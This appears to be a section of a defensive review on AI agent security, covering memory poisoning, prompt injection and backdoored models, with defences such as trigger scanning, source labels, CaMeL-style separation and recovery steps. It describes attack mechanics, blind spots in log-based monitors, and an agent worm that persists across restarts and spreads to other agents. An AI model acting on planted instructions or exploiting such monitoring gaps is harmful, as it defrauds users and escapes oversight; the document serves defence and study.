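If a weak attacker succeeds, a stronger one with the same access and more should succeed too, and a defence that stops a strong attacker will probably stop a weaker one. But a weak attacker's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. OpenClaw stored only 8% of plausible false facts from an outsider, which is no evidence about an employee who can edit its memory directly. Nor does a strong attacker's success show that a weaker one would succeed, so AgentPoison's results with direct write access are weak evidence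 about what a stranger could do by email.

This reasoning also fails when attackers differ in the kind of access they have, not just the amount. For example, an audit that finds no backdoor in a model's weights does not show that the agent will refuse to save a false address.

Even the studies of weak attackers start their tests with the agent reading the attacker's text, so they don't measure how often an attacker would reach a suitable agent. Suppose someone emails 10,000 people, and 1% of them have an assistant that processes the message and later receives a related request. An end-to-end success rate of 3%, like Sonnet 4.6's, would affect three people, and a rate of 65%, like GPT-5.5's, would affect 65. If 20% of the recipients had such an assistant, even the 3% rate would affect 60 people.

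## Which defences address which kind of access

A defender can intervene before adopting a model, when the agent saves or retrieves a memory, and when the agent takes an action. Checks on models and checks on memories each cover only some of the routes an attacker can use. Limits on the agent's actions apply whichever route the attacker used, but they also restrict what the agent can do for its user.

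### Before adopting a model

A provenance check establishes where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. An office can compare the model file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, with the one the publisher lists. Matsuoka recommends recording hashes or signed versions of everything the agent loads, including prompt templates, plug-ins and tool descriptions. A matching hash rules out tampering after publication, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in BadAgent, or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

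Malware scanners also don't address behaviour trained into a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls them a first line of defence against malicious code in model files, but treats trained-in behaviour as a separate problem.

Trigger reconstruction searches for that trained behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and works in four steps:

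1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often continues with text from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short fragments and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

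The score for a fragment x, averaged over several test prompts, is

L(x) = γA(x) + δE(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. E measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and D measures how likely it still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A trigger should make all three terms low, because a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes less uncertain about its output and becomes less likely to give its normal answer.

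The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose trigger made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner detected ten of 12 backdoored Llama models, while ICLScan, an earlier detector, detected only five even when the researchers gave it the exact harmful output.

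Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, none of its candidates had any noticeable effect, so the results looked like those of a clean model.

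The method is designed mainly for fixed strings and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier research in which the trigger was spread over a conversation or was fine-tuning itself. Some agent backdoors also have variable triggers. For example, a customer can ask for sneakers in many ways, and any of them might activate the Query-Attack.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This is good evidence that some backdoors leak very little. The test does not measure how often the full scanner would miss them, because it used simpler sampling and left out the scanner's later steps.

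The last step also needs a test for the specific kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A company checking an agent would need a further test for unexpected tool calls. It should also scan the compressed version it plans to run, since Liu and Yan's backdoor appears only after compression. A scan is still needed after fine-tuning on clean data, because BadAgent's backdoors survived that fine-tuning.

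### When the agent saves a memory

A source label records where a memory came from. Suppose the office assistant saves a supplier's new account number from an email. The label lets the harness tell that the number came from an outside sender, when it might otherwise look like something the user said. Lin and colleagues describe memory systems that label each entry with its source, version, sensitivity and time. Matsuoka proposes also recording what each entry derives from, so that a summary of a suspicious email carries the email's label.

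Labels make it possible to control what the agent saves. Under what Lin and colleagues call write authorisation, every entry must come from an authenticated source and pass an explicit check before the agent stores it. In one system they describe, VerificAgent, people review proposed memories before the agent can rely on them. This could work for a few important procedures, but an assistant that saves notes on every email would produce too many for anyone to review carefully.

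Matsuoka proposes a narrower rule that untrusted content may not create policies or permissions. An email could then add a supplier's telephone number, but not a rule that payments to that supplier need no approval. The email could still add a false account number, so Matsuoka would also make low-trust entries expire and require fresh authorisation for any important action based on a memory.

Ordinary software has to enforce these rules, because detectors and prompt warnings leave the judgement to a model and often failed against poisoned documents in the 2026 tests. A label is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. The attacker in AgentPoison, who can edit the store directly, could label a malicious entry as trusted unless the harness signs its labels with a key the attacker doesn't have.

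### When the agent retrieves a memory

MINJA works because one user's records can enter another user's prompt. Isolation, which Lin and colleagues call principal-scoped retrieval, prevents this by letting the agent retrieve only what the current user is allowed to see. The agent then can't learn from cases handled for other users, unless someone approves those cases for sharing. Isolation also doesn't protect against a malicious document that the user asks the agent to read, because the false memory it creates goes into the user's own store.

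Other defences compare the retrieved entries with one another. Lin and colleagues describe RobustRAG, which processes retrieved documents separately before combining the results, and A-MemGuard, which treats disagreement between lines of reasoning from related memories as a warning. These defences need enough of the retrieved entries to be unpoisoned, and AgentPoison is designed to ensure that none are.

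A defender could also monitor the agent's log for signs of an attack. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which a planted memory makes an agent send information to an outsider. The evidence available in the log depends on how the agent reads its memory. If the model has to call a memory tool to get the attacker's address, the log must show a lookup before the message is sent. This held in all 289 successful attacks in the main tests.

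If the harness inserts memories into the prompt, there may be no tool call to log. In a version of MINJA run on GPT-4.1, the log recorded the agent reading the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool, but in none of the 141 where the harness supplied the record. These results mostly follow from the two designs, and they suggest that a detector monitoring only tool calls could detect OpenClaw searching its memory, but not HERMES loading its memory at the start of a session. The harness can fix this by logging its own retrievals as separate events, which standard monitoring tools already support.

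Even a complete log is not enough to separate attacks from normal work, because a helpful agent also looks up a contact and then sends an email. Leong's detector flagged 24.7% of harmless sessions when looking something up was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the detector would catch 98 of them. At the lower false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 2,445 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

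An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. This combination had looked perfect because every harmless email in the original tests went to a colleague. Leong then gave two models legitimate tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers and auditors. The recipient check necessarily flagged all 129 resulting emails, and requiring the detector to flag them too still left 58 (45%) flagged, so Leong withdrew the recommendation. Retrieval logs remain useful after an incident, when an investigator needs to know which notes were in the prompt before a payment.

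### When the agent acts

Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data goes back to the dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) attributes to Simon Willison. One model plans the task and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can only return values.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this pattern into a complete system. When the user asks the office assistant to pay this week's invoices, it would work roughly as follows:

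1. The planning model turns the request into a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each, and makes the payments.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoices and returns the values that the program asked for.
3. The software running the program keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those origins against a security policy and refuses calls that the policy forbids.

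An instruction in an invoice to forward the whole inbox can't add that step to the program. But the invoice can still supply a false account number, and the unchanged program would then pay the wrong person. The policy has to prevent this, for example by blocking payments to an account whose number comes only from an email.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can let the assistant send email but block messages that contain data from the wrong source.

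Matsuoka reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place. The defence accounts for only part of the other 33%, since agents in the original AgentDojo tests also failed many tasks without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and the security as substantially better than that of tool filtering, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. It predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper also addresses multi-agent systems, where an injection that one agent reads in a database can spread to another.

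CaMeL's protection has some gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that features of Python, the language CaMeL's programs use, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Garby describes a small leak that occurs when a program skips a branch. CaMeL does not label what the branch would have affected, so the result can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the data that decided whether the branch ran. Garby considers one such leak unremarkable, since most systems of this kind tolerate one per run.

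FIDES, like CaMeL, separates the two roles and tracks the origin of data, and Garby says both report strong results on AgentDojo. Progent instead uses a policy language to specify which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Matsuoka notes that its developers tested it on AgentPoison as well as on prompt injections.

Together, separation and limited permissions can contain all three kinds of attack, though in different ways:

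- **Text read during the task.** The planning model never sees the injected instruction, so the instruction can't change the plan. The policy limits what false values can do.
- **Poisoned memory.** The same protection applies if the system treats memories as untrusted data. If the planning model reads them as part of the user's request, a false preference can change the plan itself. Lin and colleagues warn that defences against injection largely work within one session and do not fully address memory that outlasts it.
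- **A backdoor in the weights.** A trigger on a web page can't reach the planning model, but one in the user's request can make it write a malicious program. The policy still applies to that program, because ordinary software enforces it.

Adaptive attacks broke most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested because a search could find wording that a model accepted. A fixed rule about which accounts an assistant may pay doesn't depend on wording, but it works only if every possible action passes through the same check. If the assistant can also make payments through a browser that the rule doesn't cover, an attacker can use the browser instead.

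Matsuoka cites *AgentWorm*, a 2026 study that suggests how much harder an enforced limit is to get past than a warning. A single message made an OpenClaw agent write the attack into its startup file, carry it out after a restart and pass it to other agents. The most specific warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox that kept the agent from changing its startup file reduced the rate for the full chain to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

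### Several routes to the same harm

Matsuoka analyses a worst case in which many agents carry the same dormant instruction and then destroy data at about the same time. The attack can arrive in three ways:

- The agents install a model or plug-in that already contains the instruction, and a widely distributed message later activates it.
- The agents start out clean and pick up the instruction through memory or configuration, and a later message activates it.
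- One compromised agent passes the attack to others.

An attack by any of the three routes succeeds only if six conditions hold. A hidden instruction must exist, persist until it is needed and encounter its trigger. The agent must have the authority to act and a valuable target within reach, and the victims must fail to contain the damage or recover in time.

A defensive cut set is a group of conditions that, if blocked together, close every attack route. Matsuoka looks for minimal cut sets, which fail if any member is left unblocked. Blocking any one of the six shared conditions is enough. A defender who can't block any of those must block either trigger delivery and spread between agents, or compromised releases, later planting and spread between agents.

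Neither scanning models nor filtering incoming messages would block every attack route on its own, even if it worked perfectly. Scanning addresses only compromised releases, so it misses agents that pick up the instruction later. Filtering could stop triggers sent from outside, but it would not stop agents from infecting one another.

For the office assistant, suppose the harm is a payment to a thief. It can start with a backdoored model that meets its trigger (B), a false account number in memory (M) or a malicious email in the current session (E). In each case, the assistant must also be able to pay an unapproved account (P), and nobody must stop or reverse the payment in time (N):

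harm = P and N and (B or M or E)

The minimal cut sets are {P}, {N} and {B, M, E}. A defender who can't block P or N has to close all three routes:

| Control | Backdoored model | False memory | Malicious email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the model | Catches some | No effect | No effect |
| Filter incoming emails | May block a trigger sent by email | May prevent new entries, but leaves old ones | Catches some |
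| Approve memory writes | No effect | Catches some | No effect |
| Pay only approved accounts | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |

The last control works only if the payment software enforces it and the assistant can't edit the list of approved accounts. Staff could confirm new accounts by calling a phone number they already have, rather than one from the email. This cut set covers only the harm in the formula, so a compromised assistant could still pay a genuine supplier twice or leak the invoices. Each of those harms would need its own analysis.

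Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. The list of approved accounts can still stop the payment without detecting the attack, because it blocks any payment to an account that isn't on it, whether the account number came from the weights, memory or an email.

Chu also sorts 116 papers by the layer they concern and the delay before the harm. Seven of the 28 combinations have no published defence, and three of those seven have documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone and covered papers only up to April 2026, so the exact counts are uncertain. The gaps are still a reason to prefer controls that do not depend on recognising a particular kind of attack.

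### Recovery after an attack

Each way of resetting an agent removes something different:

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Injected text in the current prompt | Memories, startup files, scheduled tasks and weights |
| Delete a memory | That entry | Copies, configuration files and weights |
| Replace the model | A backdoor in the old weights | Memories, knowledge base, skills and configuration files |
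| Reinstall skills and configuration | Malicious instructions stored there | Memories and weights |

In the *AgentWorm* tests, the malicious startup instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Matsuoka also describes a real case from May 2026, in which the Mini Shai-Hulud malware spread through about 323 software packages and added a command to Claude Code's settings. The command stole credentials again at the start of each session, so neither clearing the conversation nor changing the model would have removed it.

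Deleting a poisoned memory can fail for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues note that traces may remain in places such as conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn and stores shared with other agents. They find few defences designed for this stage, and few tests of whether a system has forgotten something. Researchers have traced poisoned entries back to their source in fixed document collections, but an agent's memory keeps changing.

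Restoring an older copy of the memory is easier if someone knows when the attack began. Suppose the office assistant saved a false account number on 3 March and the office found out on 31 March. Restoring the copy from 2 March would remove the number and everything based on it, but also four weeks of legitimate notes. If notes had source labels and summaries kept those labels, the office could delete only what came from the malicious email.

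Matsuoka advises containing the agent before looking for the cause. The office would first revoke the assistant's passwords and access keys, stop it from forwarding messages or synchronising its memory, and make shared files read-only. These steps limit the damage even if nobody yet knows whether the problem is in the weights, the memory or a plug-in. Investigators would then save the logs and record the exact version of every component before anyone changes it.

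The office can then rebuild each part from a source it trusts. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing memory from records of known origin, since a backup of the whole store may contain the same poison. The office must also prevent other agents from copying the old entries back. It should issue new credentials, test the assistant with harmless decoy tasks and restore its access gradually. It should keep at least one backup offline or under separate control, because a compromised agent that can delete files might otherwise delete the backups too.
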